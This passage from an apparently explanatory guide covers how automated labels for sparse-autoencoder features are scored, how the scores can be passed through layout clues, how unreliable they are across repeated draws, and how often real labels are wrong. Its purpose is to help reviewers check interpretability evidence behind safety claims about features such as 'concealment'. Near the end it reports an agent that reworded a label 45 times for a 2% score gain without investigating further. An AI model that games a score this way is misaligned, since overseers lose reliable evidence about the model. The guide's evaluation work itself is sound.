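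For the label "years 2000 to 2009", a correct item has "2000" marked and an incorrect one has a word like "the" marked, and the scorer classifies both correctly. Only an item with a year like "2005" marked would show that the label is too broad, and randomly chosen tokens will seldom include one. Fuzzing can therefore catch a label that names the wrong word in the right passage, but it reveals little about the hit rate.

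EleutherAI also found that its scorer "utterly fails" on the wrongly marked passages. These should have been the easy part of the test, since the wrong marks were on random tokens. A reviewer should ask for separate results on correct and incorrect items, because an average can hide the fact that a scorer accepts nearly everything. A scorer may also do well without the label by using clues in the items, as *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) reports.

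### Embedding and surprisal

Two cheaper methods also use the label to separate activating passages from silent ones. In embedding scoring, a small model turns the label and each passage into vectors. Each passage's rating is the similarity between its vector and the label's, and the score is the AUC of those ratings. Paulo and colleagues used a model with 400 million parameters, which cost about $50 per 100,000 features. The method works best when an activating passage is about the subject the label names. It can fail when the label describes a small grammatical word.

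Surprisal scoring relies on how well a language model predicts the passage x after reading the label z:

value of the label = log p(x | z) − log p(x | "Various unrelated sentences")

A good label should make passages that activate the feature easier to predict, and should help less with passages that don't. The score is the AUC for separating the two groups by how much the label helps. Like detection, both methods use passages chosen by activation, so a high score is weak evidence of a high hit rate.

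### How far the scores agree

These methods appear to measure different properties, since they rank the same labels differently. When Paulo and colleagues compared them on 800 labels, the rank correlation with simulation was 0.75 for fuzzing, 0.44 for detection and 0.15 for surprisal.

Their individual cases show where the differences come from:

- A feature labelled as verbs that link a subject to additional information scored 0.90 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. The scorer recognised a marked "is" as a linking verb. Without the marks, it could not tell which passages would activate the feature, since almost any passage contains such a verb.
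- A feature labelled as web addresses with query parameters scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation. Telling a marked address from other marked text is easy, while predicting which parts of the address activate the feature is hard.
- A feature labelled as logical operators and conjunctions scored 0.73 on simulation and 0.43 on embedding. The scorer correctly picked out the word "plus", but sentences containing "plus" have little else in common with the label.

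A high fuzzing score with a low detection score suggests that a label names the right kind of word but leaves out the context. For a safety feature, the labels "words about hiding" and "a model hiding its own actions" could both score well on fuzzing, but only the second would support a claim about concealment.

Paulo and colleagues also asked people to rate how well 81 labels matched passages, on a four-point scale from unrelated to describing the activation of the tokens. The ratings covered about 700 passages. Their rank correlation was 0.69 with fuzzing scores, 0.60 with simulation, 0.59 with detection, 0.34 with surprisal and 0.32 with embedding.

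With 81 labels, a 95% interval around 0.69 runs from roughly 0.55 to 0.79, so fuzzing's lead over simulation and detection is uncertain. Human ratings also don't establish whether a label is correct. A person who sees only passages that activate the feature can judge whether the label covers them, but cannot notice a "2005" that does not activate it.

### Two sanity checks for a score

Oikarinen and colleagues tested the scoring formulas. They started with units that had a suitable concept and a record of which inputs contained that concept. Then they damaged the record in two ways and checked whether the score fell.

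The missing-labels test removes the concept from a random half of the inputs that had it, which imitates a label that is too narrow. The extra-labels test adds the concept to random inputs until twice as many have it, which imitates a label that is too broad. A sound measure should fall in both cases.

They ran the tests on real units from vision and language models and on simulated units that matched their concepts perfectly. A measure passed if its score fell noticeably for more than 90% of units in every test. The table gives the results for real units.

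| Measure | Score fell with missing labels | Score fell with extra labels | Overall result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label coverage alone | 99% | 0% | Fail |
| Hit rate alone | 46% | 100% | Fail |
| Plain accuracy | 24% | 70% | Fail |
| Balanced accuracy | 99% | 54% | Fail |
| AUC | 95% | 59% | Fail |
| Correlation, top and random texts | 88% | 60% | Fail |
| Correlation, all texts | 99% | 100% | Pass |
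| F1 | 94% | 100% | Pass |
| Intersection over union | 94% | 100% | Pass |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 96% | 99% | Pass |

Cosine similarity also passed, but adding a constant to every activation can badly distort it. F1 is the harmonic mean of the hit rate and label coverage, so it is high only when both are high. Intersection over union is the number of texts that both fit the label and activate the feature, divided by the number that do either. For feature 812, F1 is 0.53 and intersection over union is 0.36. When the label and the feature are each treated as on or off, their correlation over all 10,000 passages is 0.56, well below the developer's score of 0.85.

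Most of the failures occur because the units fire rarely. For a simulated unit that fires on a share r of inputs, broadening the label to cover twice as many inputs halves the share of labelled inputs on which the unit fires, but lowers balanced accuracy by only r / (2·(1 − r)). That is 0.056 if the unit fires on 10% of inputs, and 0.0005 if it fires on 0.1%. F1 falls by a third in both cases. Balanced accuracy is therefore least informative about broad labels for SAE features, which are designed to fire rarely and are the units developers now cite.

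The two correlation rows use the same formula and differ only in the choice of texts. For the version that failed, Oikarinen and colleagues took 25 inputs from the top 0.2% of activations and 25 at random. They also tested how well each measure picked out the correct label for units with known meanings. Ordinary correlation scored highest, at 0.88 out of 1, while the top-and-random version scored 0.66.

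Including many top examples is fine if the calculation corrects for it. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, show how to do this for human ratings of vision models. They favour images that strongly activate the neuron and that a model predicts will fit the label. They then weight each image inversely to its chance of selection relative to uniform sampling, so an image 50 times as likely to be selected counts a fiftieth as much. This gave similar accuracy to uniform sampling with about a thirtieth of the ratings. Together with a better way of combining raters' answers, it cut the estimated cost of their study from $108,000 to $720.

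The researchers had to combine raters' answers carefully because raters made mistakes on about 13% of images. When few images fit the label, that is enough for wrong acceptances to outnumber correct ones. Language models used as scorers have the same problem with rare concepts, so even a sound formula needs a scorer with a low error rate.

Passing both checks is a minimum requirement. A correlation or F1 score still combines two kinds of error into one number, so a reviewer who needs the hit rate should ask for it.

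### FADE's four measures

One alternative is to score different properties of a label separately. Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, use four measures:

- Clarity: a language model writes texts from the label, and the measure compares the feature's activations on them with its activations on random natural texts.
- Responsiveness: a language model rates natural texts, chosen by activation, for how well they fit the label. The measure compares activations on texts that fit with activations on texts that don't.
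- Purity: using the same rated texts, this measures whether the strongest activations are all on texts that fit.
- Faithfulness: this measures how far changing the feature's activation can make the model produce more text that fits the label.

Clarity and responsiveness use the absolute Gini coefficient, |2·AUC − 1|, where AUC is the chance that the feature is more active on a text that fits the label than on one that doesn't. If the feature is either on or off and ties count as half, the coefficient equals the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, as long as the hit rate is higher. How ties are counted is worth checking because SAE features are exactly zero on most texts. If ties counted as zero, a feature that never fired could get a perfect score.

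Purity is average precision. To calculate it, evaluators sort the texts from strongest to weakest activation. At each text that fits the label, they record the share of texts so far that fit, then they average those shares. If the first, second and fourth texts out of five fit, purity is (1 + 1 + ¾) / 3, or about 0.92. If the third, fourth and fifth fit, it is about 0.48. Purity is a form of label coverage that gives extra weight to strong activations, and it can reveal a second meaning that a simulation score misses.

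Clarity is the measure most likely to show that a label is too broad, because it uses texts that a model writes from the label. One feature in Puri and colleagues' examples fires on the expression "under someone's belt", but its label is just "belt". Clarity is low because a model asked to write about belts will mostly write about clothing. Responsiveness and purity are high because they use texts chosen by activation, and the strongly activating ones contain the word "belt".

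Clarity, like the hit rate, can be perfect for a label that is too narrow, such as "dog" for a feature that fires on all pets. A reviewer therefore needs to check both clarity and purity.

Puri and colleagues applied the measures to labels for neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, written by an explainer trained on labels with high simulation scores. Many labels with high simulation scores had low purity. The top tenth by simulation score were only slightly better than average on clarity and responsiveness, and were worse than average on purity. Selecting labels by simulation score can therefore favour ones that miss part of what the unit responds to.

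Neuronpedia, an online library of features, has labels for SAE features of the open model Gemma 2. In a dictionary of about 16,000 features, these labels averaged 0.43 for clarity, 0.67 for responsiveness and 0.60 for purity. In a dictionary four times as large, they averaged 0.29, 0.64 and 0.56. Puri and colleagues suspect that larger dictionaries divide concepts more finely, which makes precise labels harder to write. If so, labels from large dictionaries need a stricter test of whether they are too broad.

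FADE discards texts that the rater judges to fit the label only partly, as does *Semantic Regexes* (2025). These are often the borderline cases a reviewer most needs to see. In one comparison, GPT-4o rated 24,766 texts as partial fits and 19,716 as clear fits, so the rule would remove more than half of the texts that fit at least partly. A concealment feature that also fires on ordinary discretion could then look purer than it is.

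None of the four measures checks whether a label distinguishes the feature from its neighbours, meaning other features that fire on many of the same texts. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) describes a set of labels in which 101 features share the label "plural nouns". It proposes discrimination scoring, in which a judge uses only the label to choose the feature's own texts over its neighbours' texts. This is much harder than choosing them over random passages, and a label as broad as "plural nouns" would do badly.

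### Matching scores to error rates

The table assumes the scorer applies the label correctly. "With firing frequency" means the developer must also report how often the feature fires in the transcripts that the safety claim covers.

| Score | Hit rate | Label coverage | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation on top and random texts | Mostly hidden | Mainly for strong activations | Not given |
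| Correlation, F1 or intersection over union on all texts | Affects the score, but not given separately | Affects the score, but not given separately | Not given |
| Detection | Poorly estimated for rare features | Yes, if reported separately for activating passages | Yes, with coverage and firing frequency |
| Fuzzing | Mostly hidden | Partly: whether the label fits the active tokens | Not given |
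| Embedding and surprisal | Mostly hidden | Only indirectly, through a ranking | Not given |
| Clarity | Approximately, on generated texts | No | Affects the score slightly |
| Responsiveness | Distorted by the choice of texts | Only indirectly | Distorted by the choice of texts |
| Purity | Mostly hidden | Yes, with extra weight on strong activations | Not given |
| Faithfulness | No | No | No |

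## Check that the score depends on the label and would repeat

Every entry in that table assumes that the scorer's answers come from the label. But the layout of a test can also reveal the answers, one small test can produce a high score by luck, and even features of a network with random weights can score well. A developer can check for all three problems and publish the results without releasing any activating examples.

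### Can a scorer do well without the label?

Neuronpedia stores past fuzzing tests, and in those for GPT-2 small, the layout of the excerpts reveals the answers. The software cuts a 17-token excerpt around each peak in the feature's activation, so the peak is usually the ninth token. It then marks the most active tokens, which almost always include the ninth. In excerpts where the feature is inactive, it marks random tokens, which almost never include the ninth. Anyone can pass the test by answering "yes" whenever the ninth token is marked, without seeing the label or understanding the text.

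In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Xupeng Chen calculated how well such label-free rules perform. The GPT-2 small data were 1,001 stored runs covering 500 randomly chosen features, and 91.3% of the activating excerpts had their peak in the centre. The table compares the rules with language models that had the label, using balanced accuracy for fuzzing and correlation for simulation.

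| Test items | Label-free rule | Rule | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia fuzzing, GPT-2 small | "Yes" if the centre token has a mark | 0.979 | 0.838 |
| Neuronpedia fuzzing, GPT-2 small | "Yes" if the number of marks differs from that in silent excerpts | 0.969 | 0.838 |
| Neuronpedia fuzzing, Gemma 2 | The same rule on the number of marks | 0.981 | 0.794 |
| Fuzzing with EleutherAI's current library | "Yes" unless one fixed position has a mark | 0.978 | No stored scores |
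| OpenAI simulation, GPT-2 XL neurons | Predict activity in the first five excerpts only | 0.227 | 0.160 |

The number of marks is a clue because Neuronpedia's software counts tokens differently for activating and silent excerpts. In activating excerpts, it marks only tokens that reach 30% of the highest activation, an average of 1.9 for GPT-2 small. The quota of marks for silent excerpts also counts weakly active tokens and comes to 3.6. The Gemma 2 excerpts are 127 tokens long and the highest activation can be anywhere in them, so the rule about the centre token scores only 0.552. The number of marks is still a clue in these excerpts, although this result is based on just 12 features.

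Centred excerpts also make high simulation scores possible without the label. Take 25 excerpts of 17 tokens, or 425 tokens in all. If the feature fires equally strongly on the centre token of 20 excerpts and nowhere else, predicting 1 on all 25 centre tokens and 0 on the rest gives:

r = (425·20 − 20·25) / √(20 · 405 · 25 · 400) ≈ 0.89

On the real GPT-2 small excerpts, this prediction had an average correlation of 0.732.

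The rule for OpenAI's neurons works because the published data list each neuron's five top-activating excerpts first. GPT-4 did not see the excerpts in that order, so it could not have used this clue. Chen also devised the rule after looking at the data, which gives the rule an advantage.

### Do scorers use these clues?

There is little evidence that scorers rely on whether the centre token is marked. On the first 50 features, Chen found 16 items per scorer for which accepting only excerpts with a marked centre token would give the wrong answer. Eleven were activating excerpts with an unmarked centre token, and the three scorers each accepted nine or ten of them. The other five had a marked centre token but did not activate the feature, and the scorers rejected them all. A scorer that used the label would behave this way, but 16 items are too few to be conclusive.

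It is less clear whether scorers use the number of marks. They tended to do better on features where that rule did well, with rank correlations of about 0.3. They may have used the clue, or features that fire on one or two sharply defined tokens may be easier for both the scorers and the rule.

The figure of 0.979 also depends on Chen's reconstruction of which tokens had marks. Neuronpedia does not store this information, so Chen recreated the marks from the software's code and had to infer which version had run. If the marks in silent excerpts were instead in random places, the centre rule would score 0.880 and beat the language models on only 523 of the 1,001 runs. The rule based on the number of marks does not depend on where they fall.

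A scorer trained on such excerpts is a greater worry. Chen trained a small model to predict which tokens a feature fires on, and it reached a correlation of 0.526 on new features. The same model trained without labels reached 0.438. On ordinary text without centred peaks, the correlation for the model trained with labels fell to 0.193. If a developer uses a specially trained scorer, a reviewer should ask what data it was trained on.

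For 49 of the features, Chen removed the position clue by cutting 64-token windows from web text at random distances from the peak. Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers, then had a correlation of 0.331 when given the real labels and 0.013 when given shuffled labels, which belong to other features. Using the best fixed position for all features gave 0.015. Llama 3.1 8B had a correlation of 0.194 with the real labels and 0.019 with shuffled ones. Both scorers therefore got most of their score from the label.

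A stricter baseline, which uses the real activations to choose the best position for each feature, scores 0.171. Jev clearly beat this baseline, but Llama did not.

Jev's scores were lower on the new windows than on Neuronpedia's excerpts for 44 of the 49 features, and the average fell from 0.478 to 0.331. The order of the features changed less, with a rank correlation of 0.732 between the two sets. These tests are therefore a reason to distrust the level of a score on centred excerpts, but they do not show that the clue changes the order of the features. The drop in level may also have other causes, because the new windows are longer and include more text on which the feature does not activate.

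Clues from marks need a different fix, and Chen proposes giving each silent excerpt the pattern of marks from a randomly chosen activating excerpt. Rules based only on marks would then score 0.5 on average. Chen derived this result mathematically but did not build the test.

### What each control can catch

A developer should report the score of the best label-free rule and the scorer's score with shuffled labels, both on the same test items. The first shows how high a score is possible without the label, and the second shows how well that particular scorer does without the right label. Both are needed because a scorer may ignore a clue that a simple rule could exploit. In detection, which uses no marks, Jev's balanced accuracy on 50 features was 0.803 with real labels and 0.504 with shuffled ones.

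Shuffled labels are easy to outscore. If feature 812's label were replaced with "web addresses with query parameters", its score would drop sharply. But "private conversations between friends" would also outscore that replacement, even though it is wrong about much of what the feature does. Labels from features that fire on similar texts are a stricter control. Neither control would show that a label is too broad.

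Simulation scores need one more breakdown. A scorer can earn a positive correlation by knowing which excerpts contain firings without knowing which tokens fire. Chen splits the correlation into two parts:

r = r_w · √(1 − η²) · √(1 − η̂²) + r_b · η · η̂

Here r_w is the correlation within excerpts, calculated after subtracting each excerpt's average, and r_b is the correlation between those averages. η² is the share of the real activations' variance that lies between excerpts, and η̂² is the same share for the predictions.

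On the web-text windows, 0.285 of Jev's 0.331 came from within excerpts. On OpenAI's neurons, 0.027 of Jev's 0.037 lead over GPT-4 came from differences between excerpts. Which part matters depends on the safety claim. A claim that a manipulation feature fired during a cleanup is about timing, so it needs a good score within excerpts.

Omitting the usual start-of-text token can ruin an attempt to repeat these tests on an open model. When Chen recomputed activations, their median correlation with Neuronpedia's was 0.08 without the token and 0.98 with it.

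### Would the score repeat?

If the developer tested feature 812 again on a different set of passages, the score might stay near 0.85 or drop to 0.3. Van der Ben and colleagues measured how much scores change in this way in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*. They used two models, Pythia-160M and the Swiss multilingual model Apertus-8B, and aimed for about 250 features in each experiment. They scored labels by simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity, then repeated the process with one choice changed at a time:

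- **Corpus:** the Pile (a mixed collection that is mostly web text), the web corpus C4, Wikipedia or computer code.
- **Random draw:** five different selections of ten excerpts from the 100 on which the feature was most active, with a new label for each selection.
- **Explainer:** Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini.
- **Wording:** three paraphrases of the same label.

Their main measure is the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which compares lasting differences between features with changes in the same feature's score:

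ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

If scores have a standard deviation of 0.1 both between features and between repeated runs on the same feature, the ICC is 0.5, meaning half the variance in a list of scores is noise. Van der Ben and colleagues treat values below 0.5 as poor and those of at least 0.75 as good. Estimates can fall slightly below zero when there are no detectable lasting differences between features. The table gives the Pythia-160M value first and the Apertus-8B value second.

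| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Random draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Rewording the label makes little difference except in fuzzing, while changing the excerpts makes a large difference to every score. Van der Ben and colleagues call detection the most stable measure overall, yet its ICC across random draws is poor. Both can be true because detection scores changed little between draws, but the features' scores were so close together that small changes reordered them. On Pythia-160M, the average detection score stayed between 0.61 and 0.63 in all five draws, and features typically differed from that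 average by only about 0.05.

Fuzzing was unreliable in every comparison. On Pythia-160M its average was between 0.53 and 0.57, barely above the chance level of 0.5, so a repeat test had little to reproduce. The result may therefore be due to this version of fuzzing. Paulo and colleagues' version agreed well with human ratings.

For simulation on Pythia-160M, van der Ben and colleagues attribute 59% of the variance to the random draw in their main text, but 50% in their detailed breakdown, with a 95% interval of 46% to 54%. Both figures are far above the share for SAE design, which is under 7%. The breakdown leaves out differences between features, yet its percentages add up to about 100, so we can use them to compare sources of instability but not to tell how much of all score variation is noise.

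The average simulation score over 239 features was 0.52 in one draw of excerpts and −0.12 in another. If the choice of excerpts had only added independent noise to each feature's score, the average would have a standard error of about 0.02, so something must have affected the whole run. The ICC for random draws counts such a shift as noise, so the near-zero values for simulation may exaggerate how much the random choice of excerpts matters.

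A shift that affects all features equally leaves their ranking unchanged, so changes in the ranking are separate evidence of instability. Van der Ben and colleagues compared lists of the ten or twenty highest-scoring features, dividing the number of features on both lists by the number on either. With 239 features, two random lists of ten have an expected overlap of about 0.02. Between random draws, the overlap for simulation, detection and purity was close to chance or below it. With reworded labels, the overlap for simulation and detection on Apertus-8B was more than 40 times chance, near the maximum of about 50 times. A developer who picks its best-labelled features from a single draw could get an almost entirely different list from another draw.

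Similar labels can get very different scores. One Pythia-160M feature had nearly identical labels in all five draws, but its simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. Its detection score was 0.65 every time.

Differences between corpora are harder to interpret, because a feature can behave differently in code and in encyclopedia articles. But the Pile and C4 are both largely general web text, and their top ten features by simulation score overlapped less than expected by chance.

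### How many repeats are enough

Averaging over several draws reduces the noise. The Spearman–Brown formula, a standard result about repeated tests, gives the reliability of an average over k draws:

ICC of the average = k · ICC / (1 + (k − 1) · ICC)

Detection has an ICC of 0.178 on Pythia-160M, so a score must be averaged over five draws to reach a reliability of 0.5 and over 14 to reach 0.75. On Apertus-8B, where the ICC is 0.071, it takes 14 and 40 draws. Larger tests should need fewer draws, since van der Ben and colleagues used only ten activating and ten silent excerpts per detection score.

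A reviewer checking a single safety feature needs a slightly different experiment. Van der Ben and colleagues wrote new labels for each draw, which tests the whole procedure. To test one label, the developer should keep the published label fixed and change only the test passages. The useful result is the range of that feature's scores, because an ICC describes a set of features.

They say they study reliability, not validity. A label that is too broad can get the same undeserved score every time. Their results come from a single scorer, Gemini Flash, and one layer of each model, so scores could be more or less stable in other set-ups.

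### Would a random network score as well?

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compares trained Pythia models (70 million to 6.9 billion parameters) with copies whose weights were replaced with random numbers. The researchers trained SAEs on both kinds of model and had Llama 3.1 70B label and score 100 features from each SAE.

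Fuzzing and detection scores were similar for the trained and random models. In a control where each token got a new random vector every time it occurred, fuzzing scores were near chance. This suggests that the random models did well because they still turn the same word into the same starting vector each time, so an SAE can find a direction that responds to that word. For example, one feature in an untrained model fired on "papers", and its label correctly mentioned that word.

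A feature can therefore score highly even if it only detects a word and comes from a model that has learned nothing. For example, a feature that fires on "sorry" could get a respectable score with the label "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" if the test passages containing "sorry" were mostly apologies for wrongdoing.

Heap and colleagues found a difference that the average scores missed. They measured how a feature's activation is spread over different tokens, using entropy:

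H = −Σ pᵥ log₂ pᵥ

Here pᵥ is the share of the feature's total activation, across its top examples, that falls on token v. A feature that fires on only one token has an entropy of 0, and one spread evenly over eight tokens has an entropy of 3. Entropy rose in the later layers of trained models but stayed lower in random models. Only the trained models had features with both high entropy and high scores. High entropy alone proves little, since the control with new random vectors also had high entropy.

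This result means that a good average score is not enough to show that the features reflect anything the model learned. The researchers do not conclude that SAEs learn nothing from trained models.

### Random parts in the autoencoder

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) left the language models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, intact and froze parts of the SAE at random values. To score explanations, GPT-4o mini labelled 200 features per SAE and judged 50 activating and 50 silent texts for each feature. Accuracy averaged 0.90 for fully trained SAEs and about 0.87 for those with random or nearly random decoder directions.

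The small gap is weaker evidence against the labels than it first appears, because a label describes when a feature fires, and the encoder determines that. In these versions the encoder was still trained, so its features could fire on meaningful groups of texts even if the decoder's directions were random.

The nearly random directions could also move a long way towards meaningful ones during training. Each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point, which leaves room for a learned component of length up to 0.6 (since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1). That is large in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.02.

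Fixing the encoder at random values is the more relevant test, because it makes the firing pattern itself largely random. Scores then fell sharply, with only about 30% of features scoring above 0.7. But in a dictionary of 73,728 features, that still leaves many with labels that look acceptable.

Random encoders also show how well a feature can match a property by chance. Korznikov and colleagues searched for the single feature that best separated texts by properties such as sentiment, language or profession. In one set of tests on Gemma, the best feature was right 72% of the time with a trained SAE and 64% with a random encoder, while guessing would give 50%. For the features that Anthropic found with contrastive pairs, a reviewer should ask how well the best feature from a random encoder separates the same pairs.

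Another experiment by Korznikov and colleagues is relevant to claims that a concept was absent. They generated artificial data from 3,200 known features, some much rarer than others, and checked which ones SAEs found. Three of the four SAE designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, and the fourth recovered 43%. The SAEs found the most common features and missed nearly all the rare ones, even though their reconstructions captured about 71% of the variance. The artificial features occurred independently, unlike concepts in real text, so the percentages may not carry over. Still, misconduct is rare in most training data, and an SAE could lack a feature for it while scoring well on overall measures.

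Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a judgment of SAEs themselves. A reviewer can compare a feature's score with scores from a random baseline. If a quarter of the features from a random copy of the model score above 0.85, a score of 0.85 is weak evidence that feature 812 represents something the model learned.

### What to ask the developer for

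A reviewer can request four results for any label that a safety claim depends on:

- **The best label-free rule:** its score on the same test items, with a list of the rules tried. The list should include rules based on position, the number of marks and the order of excerpts.
- **A shuffled-label control:** the same scorer's results with labels from other features, including some that fire on similar texts.
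- **Repeated draws:** the range of the feature's scores on at least five new sets of test passages, with the label unchanged.
- **A random baseline:** the share of features from a randomised model, or an SAE with a random encoder, that score at least as high.

Van der Ben and colleagues add a checklist of details that every published score should include:

| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Corpus | Its name, size and kind of text |
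| Sampling | The number of activating examples and the method for choosing them |
| Draws | The number of independent draws, with a single draw acknowledged as a limitation |
| Explainer | The model's name and version |
| Stability | The ICC, the overlap between lists of top features, or both |

They suggest a minimum ICC of 0.5 and an overlap of at least twice the chance level. These minimums are low for safety evidence, since an ICC of 0.5 means half the variance is noise. The checklist omits the scorer, which the study kept the same throughout. A reviewer should ask for the scorer's name and version, because a weaker scorer can lower the score of a good label.

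In an invented example, a developer reports a simulation score of 0.85 for feature 812, compared with 0.05 for the best label-free rule and 0.02 for shuffled labels. Ten new draws give scores between 0.81 and 0.88, and only 2% of features from a random copy of the model score as high. These results would show that the score depends on the label and repeats, but the label's coverage could still be only 40%.

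## Estimate how often labels are wrong

Feature 812 is an invented example, but researchers have measured how often real labels fail. The failure rates they report range from 4% to 84%, partly because they define failure differently. None of them tested the labels of safety features in a deployed frontier model, so a reviewer cannot apply any of these rates to a system card. Their studies are more useful for learning which errors to expect and how to tell them apart.

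### High-scoring neuron labels in GPT-2 XL

In 2023, Huang and colleagues tested OpenAI's published labels for 300 GPT-2 XL neurons, drawn at random from those whose labels scored at least 0.8. To measure the hit rate, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit each label and write a sentence around each one, then checked whether the neuron fired on those sentences. To measure label coverage, they searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the text fit the label. They checked the test sentences by hand and found over 95% valid.

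The average hit rate was 64%. The average label coverage was 50%, meaning that half of the firings were on something the label did not describe. The labels still carried information, since their average F1 was 0.56, while labels paired with random neurons scored 0. Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero as a firing, so these figures include weak activations.

OpenAI's original scores did not help to pick out the better labels in this group. Their correlation with the new F1 was about −0.1, so a label scoring 0.95 deserves no more trust than one scoring 0.8. All 300 scores were between 0.8 and 1, and a range that narrow weakens any correlation, so the scores may still help to tell good labels from terrible ones.

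Some of the errors would be serious in a safety label. Huang and colleagues inspected 100 labels by hand and found at least six neurons that also fired on the opposite of their label. One, labelled as small or minor changes, fired about as strongly on big or major ones. A "concealment" feature with the same fault would also fire when a model openly discloses what it did. Another neuron, labelled "days of the week", also fired on "Google" and "Facebook" after the word "on", and failed to fire on weekdays without "on" before them. Most firings outside the labels were on unrelated but coherent concepts.

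The measured rates also depend on how the reader interprets the label. More than 30% of OpenAI's labels contain the phrase "related to", and it is unclear whether a label like "pizza and related food items" includes all Italian food. Another label reads "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", and it is unclear whether question marks fit. Developers who report a hit rate should therefore state which borderline texts they counted as fitting the label.

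Huang and colleagues then tested whether the neurons affected the model's answers. GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2000 is" with 2001. If a set of neurons represents the year, copying their activations from that prompt into "The year after 2023 is" should change the answer to 2001. They tried such swaps for concepts such as numbers, verbs and locations, which together account for about 80,000 of the labels. They swapped from 1% to 100% of the neurons in a group, starting with those with the highest-scoring labels for the concept.

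On most tasks, choosing neurons by their labels worked about as well as choosing them at random. Number labels did somewhat better. Choosing the neurons whose activations best tracked the concept worked far better than either, and in the first layer the top 20% by this measure accounted for 80% of the effect. So some neurons carried the concepts, but the labels were poor at identifying them. Huang and colleagues found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the answer as expected, though this may be more because single neurons are poor units of analysis than because the labels are wrong.

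### A manual check of 50 SAE features

Labels for SAE features also fail often, even though these features should be easier to label than neurons. In 2026, Parkhamchuk and Payne checked labels for the first 50 features of an SAE trained on Gemma 2 2B. Claude Haiku 4.5 had written the labels with EleutherAI's library. To pass, a label had to cover most of the feature's activations, be short, hold up on edge cases, have clear boundaries and mention any clear effect the feature had on the model's output. Nineteen of the 50 labels (38%) failed.

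| Kind of failure | Labels | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Too broad or too narrow | 7 | A list of tokens that misses a pattern of paragraph breaks |
| Describes the input when the feature is about the next token | 7 | A feature that anticipates a word related to applications |
| Factually wrong | 2 | "Short substrings" for a feature that fires on tokens ending in "u" |
| Correct but hard to read | 3 | An 89-word list of weekdays and times for dates in event announcements |

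Only two of the 50 labels, or 4%, were plainly wrong, and three of those counted as failures were accurate. Nine labels, or 18%, had the wrong scope or the wrong concept, which is closer to the rate that matters for a presence claim. The seven labels that missed a feature's role in predicting the next token could also mislead a reviewer. If a "deception" feature fires because the model is about to write the word "deceive", a reviewer could mistake a prediction about wording for a sign of intent. With only 50 features, the 95% interval around the 38% failure rate runs from 26% to 52%.

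Parkhamchuk and Payne also tried to write better labels. They built an agent that could test hypotheses on new texts, steer the model and revise its label, and they had interpretability researchers write labels using Neuronpedia's tools. They scored both sets of labels, along with the original method's, on 27 features.

| Method | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI's library | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% |
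| Agent with tools | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% |
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% |

The experts had the best score on only one feature. One expert wrote that a feature fires on "so" or "thus" in "so far" or "thus far", and on "to" in "to date". This label scored 59% on detection, while the machine-written "The phrase 'so far'" scored 97.5%. Parkhamchuk and Payne suggest that the scorer applies labels with qualifications poorly, even when they are more accurate. They also see weak evidence that some features have no clean one-sentence description. They did not measure hit rates for the two sets of labels, so how much more accurate the experts were is uncertain.

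A developer who chooses among candidate labels by score could still discard the more accurate one. In pursuit of a higher score, the agent rephrased its label for one feature 45 times in a row for a gain of 2%, without investigating the feature any further.

### How often texts written from a label activate the feature

*SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured something close to a hit rate on larger open models. A language model wrote texts from each label, and the researchers counted how many triggered the feature. They compared Neuronpedia's default labels, written by GPT-4o mini, with labels from two stronger explainers on two layers of each open model.

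| Model and layer tested | GPT-4o mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, first | 21% | 40% | 39% |
| Gemma 2 9B, second | 28% | 49% | 49% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, first | 34% | 56% | 54% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, second | 28% | 50% | 47% |
| Gemma 2 27B, first | 38% | 44% | 35% |
| Gemma 2 27B, second | 16% | 19% | 19% |

Within a row only the labels change, so any improvement comes from better labels. On Gemma 2 9B, the stronger explainers nearly doubled the rate. One default label for that model was about coding syntax and web development, but the feature responded to the programming language Dart. A text about an HTML template, written from that label, produced an activation of zero.

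In the second layer of Gemma 2 27B, a stronger explainer hardly helped. He and colleagues also trained an explainer to write labels from which texts that activate the feature could be generated, but it reached only 27% in this layer, compared with 46% to 58% in the others. The remaining failures in this layer may come from the features themselves, or from generated texts that lack something required to activate them.

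When two labels for a feature disagree, either one could be wrong. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), researchers trained a model to describe features and had a second model compare the descriptions with automatic labels. They then read 100 descriptions that had scored zero. Of these zero scores, 27% came from real errors by the trained model and 43.5% from poor automatic labels. The sample contained only disagreements, so 43.5% is not an error rate for labels in general.

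### The same meaning in another language

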